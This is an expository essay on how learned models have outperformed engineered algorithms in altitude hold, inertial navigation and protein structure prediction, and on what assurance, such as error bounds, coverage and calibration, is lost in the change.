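# Where learned models outperform engineered algorithms, and what is lost in assurance

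## What do engineers know about an algorithm they built by hand?

Aircraft, power stations, medical devices and weather services depend on algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures that turn measurements into estimates, forecasts or commands. For most of the history of computing, specialists engineered these algorithms by hand, choosing their steps and parameters from physics, mathematics or knowledge of the field. A learned model is a function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting its parameters to data or rewards. Over the past decade, learned models have outperformed engineered algorithms that specialists had refined for much longer, in fields including inertial navigation, protein structure prediction, control and weather forecasting.

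Engineers can often explain why an algorithm they built by hand works, when it will fail and how large its errors can be. That knowledge supports assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will do what its users require. Learned models usually lack such an explanation, even when they are more accurate.

Civil aviation has specified in unusual detail what the account must contain, and its terms are useful in other fields. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes verification from validation. Verifying a system means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that it meets its stated requirements, while validating it means showing that the requirements themselves are complete and correct. Certification is a regulator's or accredited body's formal finding that a product meets the applicable rules. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024)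 defines a failure mode as a specific way in which a system or part may fail. A pump, for example, may stop when it should run or keep running when it should stop. Engineers study each failure mode together with its causes and effects.

### A small example: holding altitude

Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, air traffic controllers may separate aircraft by as little as 1,000 feet vertically. For newer aircraft types in that airspace, the FAA (2012) requires an automatic system that holds the aircraft within 65 feet of its chosen altitude in straight and level flight and smooth air. Engineers want written requirements like this, which give both a number and the conditions under which it applies. These conditions are part of the operational domain, the circumstances in which a system is designed and approved to work.

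A very simple program could do the job. Many times a second it compares two altitudes and commands a climb rate in proportion to the gap:

climb rate = k × (selected altitude − measured altitude)

Suppose the engineers choose k = 0.1 per second. An aircraft 50 feet too low then climbs at 5 feet per second and slows its climb as the gap closes. Real autopilots have more terms, but the reasoning is similar.

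Engineers can trace every line of this program. They can follow the 65-foot requirement to a more detailed one (the formula, with its value of k), then to a line of code, and then to a test that compares the line's behaviour with the requirement. They can also trace in reverse, where a line of code with no requirement behind it points to a gap in the requirements or to a function nobody asked for.

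The formula also lets engineers calculate the worst-case error before anyone flies the aircraft. If sinking air pushes the aircraft down at a steady w feet per second, the aircraft settles where the commanded climb cancels the push, so k × error = w, and the error is w/k. A push of 2 feet per second produces an error of 20 feet. The error exceeds the 65-foot limit only when the push exceeds 6.5 feet per second.

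Engineers also know which errors the formula cannot correct. If the altimeter reads 100 feet too high, the aircraft flies 100 feet too low and the program detects no error. The FAA calls the difference between displayed and true pressure altitude the altimetry system error, and limits it separately. For newer aircraft types, the average error may not exceed 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations, which covers nearly all of the spread, may not exceed 200 feet. Adding the 65 feet allowed for holding altitude gives 265 feet. Two aircraft assigned levels 1,000 feet apart, each off by that much towards the other, would still be 470 feet apart if the air is smooth and no equipment has failed.

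### When something breaks

Engineers analyse failures from two directions. From one, they start with the parts and list each failure mode and its effects. The FAA's autopilot guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), distinguishes the four types of failure in the table below. The causes and protections are typical examples for the altitude-hold loop.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Protection |
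|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Electrical power fails | Aircraft drifts off its altitude | Warning; pilot takes over |
| Hardover: control moves quickly to full travel | Servo fault | Abrupt climb or dive | Limit on the servo's authority |
| Slowover: control moves gradually away from the right value | Altimeter drifts | Slow departure from true altitude | Comparison with a second altimeter |
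| Oscillation | Worn servo linkage | Repeated climbing and sinking | Pilot disconnects the autopilot |

Engineers draw a fault tree by working downwards from an unwanted outcome, here an aircraft that leaves its altitude without anyone noticing, to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In one branch, the altimeter drifts while the comparison with the second altimeter is not working. Others pair a servo fault with a failed limiter, or a power loss with a failed warning. Suppose the altimeter drifts once in 100,000 flight hours and the comparison is out of order one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, engineers can multiply these figures to find that the branch occurs about once in 100 million hours. They then add up the rates for all the branches. The multiplication is wrong if one event, such as a maintenance error on both altimeters, can cause both failures,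 so the FAA expects a separate study of common causes.

The acceptable probability of a failure depends on its consequences. For a catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft, the guideline is about one in a billion per flight hour or less. British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which gave systems an allowance of one per ten million hours. They then divided that allowance among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The target therefore applies to each condition, not the whole aircraft, and no test programme could fly enough hours to confirm it. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The FAA also forbids any design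 in which a single failure is catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is.

Failure-rate calculations don't fit software, because a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day, whereas a part like an altimeter wears out at a rate engineers can measure. Aviation therefore gives software an assurance level from A to E, based on how bad a failure would be. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

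| Level | Worst effect of failure | Guideline for the failure condition, per flight hour | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion or less | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 or less | Statements |
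| D | Minor | About 1 in 1,000 or less | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Testing against requirements cannot reveal code that does something extra. The last column addresses this weakness with structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that those tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the grades. As an example, an altitude-hold program might disconnect itself if the altimeters disagree or the servo draws too much current. Statement coverage requires only that the tests run every line. Decision coverage requires one test in which the program disconnects and one in which it stays on. Both tests could leave the current normal, so a program missing the current check would pass. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires evidence that each condition can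 change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests, one in which only the altimeters disagree, one in which only the current is too high, and one in which neither happens. In general, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, running every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

This knowledge is not certain. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that nobody has defined an objective test measure of software quality, and that developers rely on coverage partly because they lack one. The FAA accepts that it is not feasible to analyze the failures of every piece-part in modern microcircuits. The figure of 6.5 feet per second is correct only if the aircraft responds as the equation assumes. But the assumptions are written down, so an inspector can look for false ones.

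### The same loop as a neural network

A small neural network could replace the formula. It might take the selected altitude, measured altitude, vertical speed, airspeed and pitch angle as inputs and produce a climb command. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant and passes on the sum if it is positive. Even with only two layers of 50 neurons and one output, the network has 2,901 adjustable weights and constants.

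*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers set a neural network's weights. They collect a dataset, perhaps recordings of well-flown flights, and split it into three portions. Software repeatedly measures the network's error on the training portion, calculates how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. The validation portion (the FAA uses "validation" differently) shows whether the network is merely memorising examples. The developers hold back the test portion until the end and use it to calculate the final score.

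With a learned model, the 65-foot requirement still applies, engineers can still fly the aircraft to check it, and altimeters, servos and power supplies fail as they did before. The difficulty is in the detailed requirements below it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, points out that the intended behaviour now emerges from training, whereas engineers used to write it down in "shall" statements. The data have replaced the detailed requirements, so anyone checking for completeness must check whether the recordings include enough heavy aircraft, cold air and unusual airspeeds.

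Tracing stops at the same place, because no requirement explains why the 1,417th weight is 0.32 and not 0.31. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European study's description of the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic", and adds that identical inputs may not produce identical outputs. That is true of chatbots that pick words partly at random, but a frozen altitude-hold network gives the same command for the same inputs every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues are right that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but engineers can't trace them to a reason.

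With a network, engineers also lose the simple form of the worst-case analysis, because there is no k to divide by. They lose part of the failure-mode table as well. When the altimeter drifted, the formula put the aircraft off altitude by exactly the amount of the drift. A network that also takes in vertical speed and pitch may partly compensate for the drift or may overreact to it, and the engineers have to find out which by experiment or by much more complex mathematics.

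Structural coverage remains easy to calculate for a neural network, but full coverage means very little. The code that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so one test runs practically all of it. Researchers tried counting neurons instead of lines. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), neuron coverage means that, for each neuron, at least one test activates it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and its own experiments covered all of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with two inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues put the number at one, since every input exercises every neuron to some degree. The number varies with the network and the meaning of "exercise", but it is small in all three cases.

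Stricter measures have not done much better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried one modelled on MC/DC, which looks for cases where a change in one neuron alone flips a neuron in the next layer. A useful measure would give higher coverage to test sets with more adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make the network err. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, the correlation was negative (−0.54), though this was a small experiment on one network. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested seven coverage measures in 210 configurations and also found coverage a poor indicator of fault detection. These studies concern image classifiers, not controllers, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere, because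 high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases.

As early as 2021, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* compared the existing standards with the way developers build learned systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. European regulators have since begun to ask for evidence about the training process, under the name learning assurance. The existing standards fit learned systems better at the lower assurance levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work that fitted learned components into the conventional process up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. Level C requires only statement coverage, which a network reaches trivially, but level A requires MC/DC, which has no convincing counterpart for networks.

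### Unfamiliar data and misplaced confidence

Developers can learn so little from a model's weights that they rely heavily on its test score. But the test data normally come from the same collection as the training data, so the score can be misleading under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Suppose the altitude-hold network is off by an average of 10 feet in ordinary air and 90 feet in mountain waves, the strong rising and sinking air downwind of high ground. If waves make up 1% of the test data, the average error is 10.8 feet. On a route where they make up 30%, the same network's average error is 34 feet.

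An engineered algorithm can also face conditions its designers didn't plan for, but they can at least name the assumption that failed, in this case that no push would exceed 6.5 feet per second. A network outputs a command whether or not its training covered the conditions, and engineers can't tell from the command alone which is the case.

One remedy is to have the model output a confidence level with each prediction. This is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated network outputs 95% confidence that the aircraft will stay within 65 feet over the next minute, the prediction should hold in about 950 of 1,000 such minutes. But this is an average. The network could be right 97% of the time in calm air and 57% of the time in waves, with waves present in one minute out of twenty. On a route where waves fill half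 the minutes, it would be right only 77% of the time while still outputting 95%. Calibration measured on familiar data can thus fail under distribution shift, which is when a pilot would most need it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Engineers accept these losses because learned models so often perform better, and a well-known argument holds that they will continue to do so. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of artificial intelligence and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build in human knowledge because it helps within the span of a project, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it pull ahead. Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human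 understanding of the game. Chess is an easy test because its rules are fully known and losing a game harms nobody. In navigation, control and weather forecasting, the built-in knowledge is real-world physics, which supplied the error bounds as well as the answers.

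## How did learned inertial navigation win, and what happened to its error bounds?

Inertial navigation means working out a position from motion sensors, without satellites, radio signals or cameras. Accelerometers measure acceleration and gyroscopes measure rate of turn, and the two are usually packaged together as an inertial measurement unit (IMU). Submarines and airliners carry expensive IMUs, and almost every smartphone contains a cheap one. The engineered algorithm applies little more than Newton's laws, and engineers can calculate its errors in a few lines. Learned models now beat it by a wide margin on cheap sensors, but there is no equivalent calculation for their errors.

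### Strapdown navigation and drift

In a strapdown system, the sensors sit rigidly in the vehicle or phone and turn with it. Many times a second, a computer takes four steps:

1. It adds the latest gyroscope reading to its running estimate of orientation.
2. It uses that orientation to convert the accelerometer reading to level axes (say north, east and up), and subtracts gravity.
3. It multiplies the remaining acceleration by the time step and adds the result to the velocity.
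4. It multiplies the velocity by the time step and adds the result to the position.

An error in one step carries into the next. If the accelerometer always reads too high by a constant bias b, then after t seconds the velocity is wrong by bt and the position by bt²/2. With b = 0.05 m/s², about half a percent of gravity, the position is off by 90 metres after one minute.

A gyroscope bias ε tilts the computed horizon by εt after t seconds, so the computer subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction and leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about gεt. Integrating this once gives a velocity error of gεt²/2, and integrating again gives a position error of gεt³/6. A bias of 10° per hour, or 0.0000485 radians per second, produces a position error of about 17 metres in a minute. Because this error grows with the cube of time, it overtakes the accelerometer's after about five minutes.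 By ten minutes the gyroscope's error is roughly 17 kilometres and the accelerometer's is roughly 9. *IONet* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2018) calculates that an initial orientation error of 1° also puts the position 8.56 metres out within ten seconds.

Engineers need only the sensor's data sheet and a clock to use these formulas. The formulas apply whether the sensor is in a pocket, a car or a drone, although violent motion adds errors that the data sheet also covers. Engineers can also start from the error they can accept and work back to the sensor they need. With sensors of roughly the grade that airliners carry, an accelerometer bias of 0.0005 m/s² gives an error of 90 centimetres after a minute, and a gyroscope bias of 0.01° per hour gives 2 centimetres.

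### Engineered remedies for cheap sensors

Navigation with a phone's IMU becomes useless within seconds unless the algorithm has other information. For pedestrians, engineers supplied that information from what they knew about walking.

One remedy, the zero-velocity update, uses an IMU mounted on a shoe. Whenever the foot is flat on the ground its true velocity is zero, so any computed velocity must be error, and the algorithm removes it. If this happens once a second, the accelerometer bias above adds only 2.5 centimetres of position error per step, or 1.5 metres in a minute instead of 90. But the sensor has to be on the foot, because a phone in someone's hand doesn't stop at every step.

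Step counting works with a phone. The algorithm detects steps from peaks in the acceleration and moves the position forward by one stride for each step. Yan, Herath and Furukawa (2019), in *RoNIN*, used a version with a fixed stride of 0.67 metres. Its error grows with the number of steps rather than the square of time. It assumes that the phone stays in a fixed position on the body, the person walks forwards, and each step covers the same distance. Chen and colleagues point out that a phone on a pushchair or shopping trolley may register no steps. These restrictions are serious, but engineers can write them down and users can check whether they hold.

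### Networks that learned how people walk

An accelerometer can't measure a steady speed. On a perfectly smooth road, it would read the same in a parked car as in one travelling at a steady 100 km/h. A strapdown system therefore has to calculate its velocity from its previous estimate, and any error in that estimate carries over.

Chen and colleagues explain, however, that a walker's acceleration rises and falls in a roughly regular wave whose frequency depends on walking speed, and that people take longer strides as they walk faster. A network can learn this relationship from examples and estimate speed from each short stretch of data, without integrating acceleration from the start of the journey. Their system, IONet, takes two seconds of readings at a time and outputs the distance covered and the change of heading. They trained it on one person with one phone, carried in the hand, in a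 pocket and in a handbag, and placed on a trolley, then tested it on three new people and two other phones.

Yan and colleagues gathered much more varied data. They recorded 42.7 hours from 100 people, who handled their phones as they normally would while a second phone on a harness tracked their true path. Their network, RoNIN, takes one second of readings and outputs a horizontal velocity, which needs only one integration to give a position. They compared it with earlier methods on people who were not in the training data. The errors below are root-mean-square distances between the estimated and true positions over a whole recording.

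| Method | RoNIN dataset (natural phone handling) | OxIOD dataset (easier motions) |
|---|---|---|
| Strapdown double integration | 458 m | 1,941 m |
| Step counting | 27.7 m | 3.3 m |
| IONet (reimplemented) | 32.0 m | 2.6 m |
| RoNIN | 5.1 m | 6.7 m |

RoNIN's error was less than a fifth of step counting's on natural motion, but twice step counting's on the easier dataset, where step counting's assumptions mostly held. Yan and colleagues attribute RoNIN's worse result there to poor estimates of the phone's orientation, which RoNIN takes as given. RoNIN also failed badly on a few recordings of motions that were rare in training, such as a phone in a wildly swinging handbag.

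Progress on this benchmark has since been slower. *EqNIO* (Jayanth, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the error for people not in the training data to 4.4 metres. *DiffusionIMU* (Teng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported an error of 5.3 metres in its own tests, compared with 5.8 for RoNIN and 26.2 for step counting. The largest gain came from replacing hand-written rules about walking with learned ones, and later designs have made smaller improvements.

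Turning a walker's whole route by 90° should turn the estimated route by 90° without changing its shape, but Jayanth and colleagues found that earlier networks gave a differently shaped path. EqNIO rotates the data into a standard direction, runs the network, and rotates the answer back, using layers that mathematically guarantee that the estimate turns with the route. This guarantee holds for every input, including inputs unlike its training data. It removes one source of error but does not limit the error in the estimated distance.

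### Combining a network with a Kalman filter

RoNIN discards the strapdown equations for position, although they are very accurate over a fraction of a second. Liu, Caruso and colleagues (2020), in *TLIO*, kept them and combined them with a network by means of a Kalman filter, an engineered algorithm from 1960 that weights uncertain estimates by their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). In one dimension the calculation is:

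combined estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

In TLIO, the strapdown equations supply a prediction with variance P, and the network supplies a displacement over the last second, which the filter treats as a measurement with variance R. The filter moves the prediction toward the measurement by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the difference between them. Suppose the strapdown equations give 1.50 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the network gives 1.30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then K is 0.8 and the combined estimate is 1.34 metres. If the network's standard deviation were 0.20, K would be 0.2 and the estimate 1.46 metres. The full filter also uses the difference to correct the velocity, the orientation and the sensor biases.

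The network therefore has to output an uncertainty as well as a displacement. Liu and colleagues trained it to minimise ln σ + e²/(2σ²) for each axis, where e is the displacement error and σ is the standard deviation the network outputs. A smaller σ increases the second term and a larger σ increases the first, so the average loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error for similar inputs.

TLIO's training data was 60 hours of headset recordings of people walking, climbing stairs, tidying a kitchen and playing pool. Its average position drift was 33% lower than that of a RoNIN-style network without TLIO's filter, and its heading drift was 27% lower.

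### Cars, robots and aircraft

The same approach works for other things that move in regular ways, such as cars, which mostly go where their wheels point and stay on the road surface. In *Avnet*, Qian, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate a car's orientation and velocity from a smartphone's IMU and fed both into a Kalman filter. In a parking lot, where satellite signals are often poor, the average horizontal error was 0.4% of the distance travelled, or 4 metres per kilometre. That figure comes from the team's own recordings in one kind of place. In *NeurIT*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2024) added a magnetometer and report an average drift of 0.62% for indoor robots, on 33.7 kilometres of data from three campus buildings.

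Classical navigation still leads where the sensors are good enough, as in aircraft, ships and submarines. Chen and colleagues note that these systems keep errors very small by using expensive sensors and a slow initial calibration, which would be impractical in a phone. The airliner-grade sensors described above drift by less than a metre in the first minute. An airliner covers about 15 kilometres in that time, so even if a network matched AVNet's 0.4% error, it would be 60 metres out. Over short periods, strapdown error depends mainly on elapsed time, while errors in a learned speed add up over the distance travelled, so strapdown navigation has the advantage in fast vehicles. Steady flight also has no repeated motion, like a walker's stride, from which a network could estimate speed.

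### A new flight path

Small drones are a harder case than walkers because they carry cheap sensors and have no gait. *AirIO* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on Blackbird, a dataset of fast indoor drone flights. It compared results on five flight paths that were in the training data with results on five that weren't, including one called Sphinx.

| System | Familiar paths, average error | New paths, average error | Sphinx |
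|---|---|---|---|
| Strapdown integration | 27.5 m | 20.3 m | 3.4 m |
| RoNIN | 2.2 m | 13.5 m | 11.5 m |
| TLIO | 1.2 m | 3.5 m | 2.0 m |
| IMO (for racing drones) | 0.9 m | 9.0 m | 5.6 m |
| AirIO with its filter | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 1.2 m |

The pedestrian designs, RoNIN and TLIO, did much worse than AirIO everywhere, even though Qiu and colleagues gave them the drone's true orientation. On three of the five new paths, RoNIN did worse than plain integration, which it had beaten by a factor of 89 on pedestrians. IMO is a Kalman filter with a network that also uses the rotors' thrust, and its average error rose almost tenfold on the new paths.

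Part of the trouble was that pedestrian networks first rotate the readings into level axes, where gravity is constant and carries no information. This suits walkers, but a quadrotor steers by tilting, so the direction of gravity relative to its body is an important clue to its motion. Qiu and colleagues left the readings in the drone's own axes, and this change alone cut errors by an average of 66.7% across three datasets. Giving the network the drone's orientation as an extra input cut them by a further 23.8%.

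Adding physics to a learned model can reduce error on new paths but increase it on familiar ones. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen, 2026) adds the turning forces on the drone to IMO and, like AirIO, uses the drone's own axes. Average error fell by 28% on Blackbird paths absent from training but rose from 0.93 to 1.38 metres on familiar ones. Testing only on familiar paths would therefore favour the system that performs worse on new ones.

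Another response is to train on more kinds of motion. *MosaicIMU* (2026) describes learned motion models as closely dependent on what carries the sensor, and combines features learned from vehicles, pedestrians, four-legged robots and drones. *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) reports that a single model trained on hundreds of hours of data from drones, four-legged robots, cars and people outperformed specialised models, which is good evidence that variety helps. But *A Unified Inertial Encoder for Human and Humanoid Motion* (2026) warns that accuracy can fall on motions outside the training distribution, and engineers have no data sheet showing where that distribution ends.

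### Protection levels

Pilots need to know how large their position error could be at any moment. In civil aviation, satellite navigation equipment for demanding operations, including equipment that blends in inertial data, continuously calculates a distance called the protection level. The true error should have only a very small, specified probability of exceeding this distance without warning. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit for an operation, the crew can't use the system for that operation. For one type of satellite-guided approach, which takes an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot must see the runway, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres and the allowed probability is about two in ten million per approach.

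In the simplest case, the equipment multiplies the standard deviation of the vertical error by 5.33, a multiple that a normally distributed error exceeds about once in ten million. Real errors don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so engineers enlarge the standard deviation enough that the normal curve covers the real errors even at the extremes. They analyse the effects of satellite and sensor failures separately.

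TLIO's network also outputs a standard deviation, but multiplying it by 5.33 to get an error bound assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues checked these outputs on about 60,000 samples and found over 99% of errors within three standard deviations, which is a good result for a headset. However, 0.70% of the horizontal errors fell outside that range, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution, so large errors were more common than the multiplier assumes. The recording was also too short to check errors at 5.33 standard deviations. It covered a little over three hours, and at the same sampling rate, normally distributed errors would exceed that limit about once in 23 days.

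More recording would not be enough, because the errors did not occur at random. Liu and colleagues found that, with all three axes considered together, only 0.30% of samples exceeded a threshold that 1% should exceed, so the network slightly overestimated its uncertainty overall. But all of those samples came from one recording, in which the wearer rolled around on a chair, a motion absent from the training data. TLIO also failed when someone side-stepped for three minutes, although no samples from that recording exceeded the threshold. Presumably each second's error was unremarkable, but many of the errors pointed in the same direction. An error of 5 centimetres a second in a constant direction adds up to 9 metres in three minutes.

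A network can thus be well calibrated on average and still give a false protection level. If a system outputs a vertical standard deviation of 5 metres, the protection level is 27 metres, which is within the 35-metre limit. Now suppose an unfamiliar motion makes the errors ten times larger, about the increase IMO showed on new paths, while the output stays at 5 metres. The crew would still see a protection level of 27 metres, although the true error would exceed 35 metres almost half the time.

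### Do hybrid filters restore the bound?

Hybrid filters such as TLIO and IMO appear to restore the error bound. They contain the strapdown equations, calculate a variance for every estimate, and can reject a bad output from the network. TLIO discards an update if it differs from the prediction by more than the combined uncertainty would allow 99% of the time.

The calculated variance is reliable only if the filter's assumptions hold. A standard Kalman filter assumes that errors in the prediction and the measurement are independent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TLIO breaks this assumption, because the same IMU readings drive the strapdown equations and enter the network. They reduced the problem by adding random sensor errors during training. They also multiplied the network's variances by ten, because errors in overlapping stretches of data are correlated. These sensible adjustments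 made the filter work better in tests, but neither guarantees that the resulting variance covers the true error.

The rejection test compares the network's output with the filter's prediction, which the network's earlier outputs have already shaped. The test can catch a sudden jump but may miss a steady error, which can gradually shift the prediction to match the network's output. The chair and side-stepping failures both happened with the test in place.

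The drone results also count against the reply. IMO, a hybrid filter, had a larger error on the Sphinx path than strapdown integration alone. AirIO's filter cut the average error on familiar paths from 0.49 to 0.40 metres, but on new paths the error was 1.30 metres without the filter and 1.31 with it. The AirIO comparison may understate the filter's benefit, because the network on its own appears to have received the true orientation, which the filter has to estimate. Even so, the filter did not restore the accuracy that the network lost on new paths.

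Engineers could get a guaranteed error bound by running a separate strapdown calculation that the network cannot affect. If the sensors' data sheet guarantees that the strapdown position is within B metres of the truth, and the system rejects any learned position more than B metres from the strapdown one, then any learned position it accepts is within 2B metres of the truth. With the cheap sensors from the start of this section, B is 107 metres after one minute, so the guaranteed bound is 214 metres. After ten minutes, the bound is about 52 kilometres. With airliner-grade sensors, the bound after one minute is under 2 metres, but the strapdown position alone is already guaranteed to within 1 metre.

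## How did AlphaFold overtake physics-based prediction, and when is its confidence misplaced?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) noted in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of experiments had determined structures covering only 17% of the residues (individual amino acids) in human proteins.

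Researchers spent more than 50 years trying to calculate protein structures from amino acid sequences. Their engineered methods never had an error bound like the one for strapdown navigation, so there was less assurance to lose when AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's learned model, overtook them. AlphaFold also outputs estimates of its accuracy, which are reliable for most proteins but misleading for some.

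### Energy functions and fragment assembly

A folded protein normally settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy. A physics-based program therefore needs an energy function, which scores any proposed structure, and a search method to find structures with low scores. The best-known example is Rosetta, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington began developing in the 1990s. Its energy function is a weighted sum:

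E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + …

Each term in a physics-based energy function has a physical meaning. One rises steeply when two atoms overlap, another falls when a hydrogen bond forms, and a third rises when a charged group loses contact with water.

The search is difficult because a chain of 100 residues, with only three possible shapes for each, has 3¹⁰⁰ or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements. Rosetta narrows the search by fragment assembly. It searches known structures for stretches of three or nine residues whose sequences resemble part of the target, and repeatedly swaps one into the chain. It keeps every swap that lowers the energy, and keeps a swap that raises the energy by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is adjustable. With T = 1, it keeps 37% of swaps that raise the energy by one unit, which helps the search escape from poor arrangements. Rosetta repeats the process thousands of times,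 adds atomic detail and selects among the low-energy results.

Rosetta was only partly physics-based, since it used fragments of known structures and its developers fitted some energy terms and weights to data. But people chose the terms and knew what each one represented.

Since 1994, a blind test called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has measured progress every two years. The organisers release protein sequences whose structures are not yet public, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with experiment. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* reports that Rosetta came within 1.5 ångströms (Å) of one crystal structure at CASP6 in 2004. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Such successes were rare, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*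 describes slow improvement until 2016, with difficult proteins still out of reach.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 gets most of its evidence from evolution. Suppose residues 20 and 75 touch and have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at 20, the protein may stop working unless another mutation reverses the charge at 75. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and this correlation suggests that they are close in space.

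Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the system turns such evidence into a structure:

1. Software searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, the multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position. It also retrieves known structures of close relatives, if there are any.
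2. The network sets up another table with an entry for every pair of residues, which will hold information about their relative positions.
3. A stack of 48 network blocks, the Evoformer, updates both tables, passing information between them in every block.
4. The structure module represents each residue as a small rigid triangle. All the triangles start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them into place, then sets the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another.
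5. The network takes its own output as a new input and repeats the calculation three times, refining the structure.
6. An engineered program with a physical energy function removes small violations of chemistry, such as overlapping atoms.

The Evoformer relies on attention, which updates each entry in a table with a weighted average of information from other entries. The network gives each of those other entries a relevance score s, and the weight on entry j is e^(sⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(s) over all of them. An entry that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 7.4 times the weight. Training determines how the network calculates the scores.

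The designers also built in some geometry. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The Evoformer updates the entry for each pair of residues using the other two sides of such triangles, which encourages consistent distances but doesn't enforce them. The network has no explicit term for hydrogen bonds, yet it places them well. The final physics-based clean-up makes structures more plausible but doesn't improve their measured accuracy.

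Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures available up to April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental results. They then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 further structures, and trained the final model on a mixture of experimental structures and these predictions. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences. A user can check the number of related sequences, which is one part of AlphaFold's operational domain, before relying on a prediction.

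### The CASP results

The first AlphaFold had already won its category at CASP13 in 2018. CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is above the average for a target. In the hardest category, AlphaFold's z-scores totaled 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. AlphaFold 2, a completely different network, won CASP14 in 2020 by a much larger margin. The error values in the table come from Jumper and colleagues, and the summed scores come from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

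| CASP14 measure | AlphaFold 2 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| All-atom error | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

The errors are root-mean-square distances over the best-fitting 95% of residues. Baker's group, the runner-up, by then also used neural networks to predict distances between residues, so a purely physical method would probably have been further behind. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest. Its median backbone error was 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it.

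Its successor, AlphaFold 3 (2024), also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. It replaces the rigid triangles with a method called diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to the known positions of atoms, and the network learns to remove it. To predict a structure, the network starts from random positions and removes noise step by step, so different starts can give different structures. Because it works with individual atoms, it doesn't need a separate design for each kind of molecule. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* calls such systems co-folding models because they generate the protein and its partner together, whereas older docking programs fitted a ligand (a small molecule that binds to a protein) into a finished structure. Boltz and Chai-1 are open counterparts with publicly released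 trained weights, and Baker's laboratory produced another, RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

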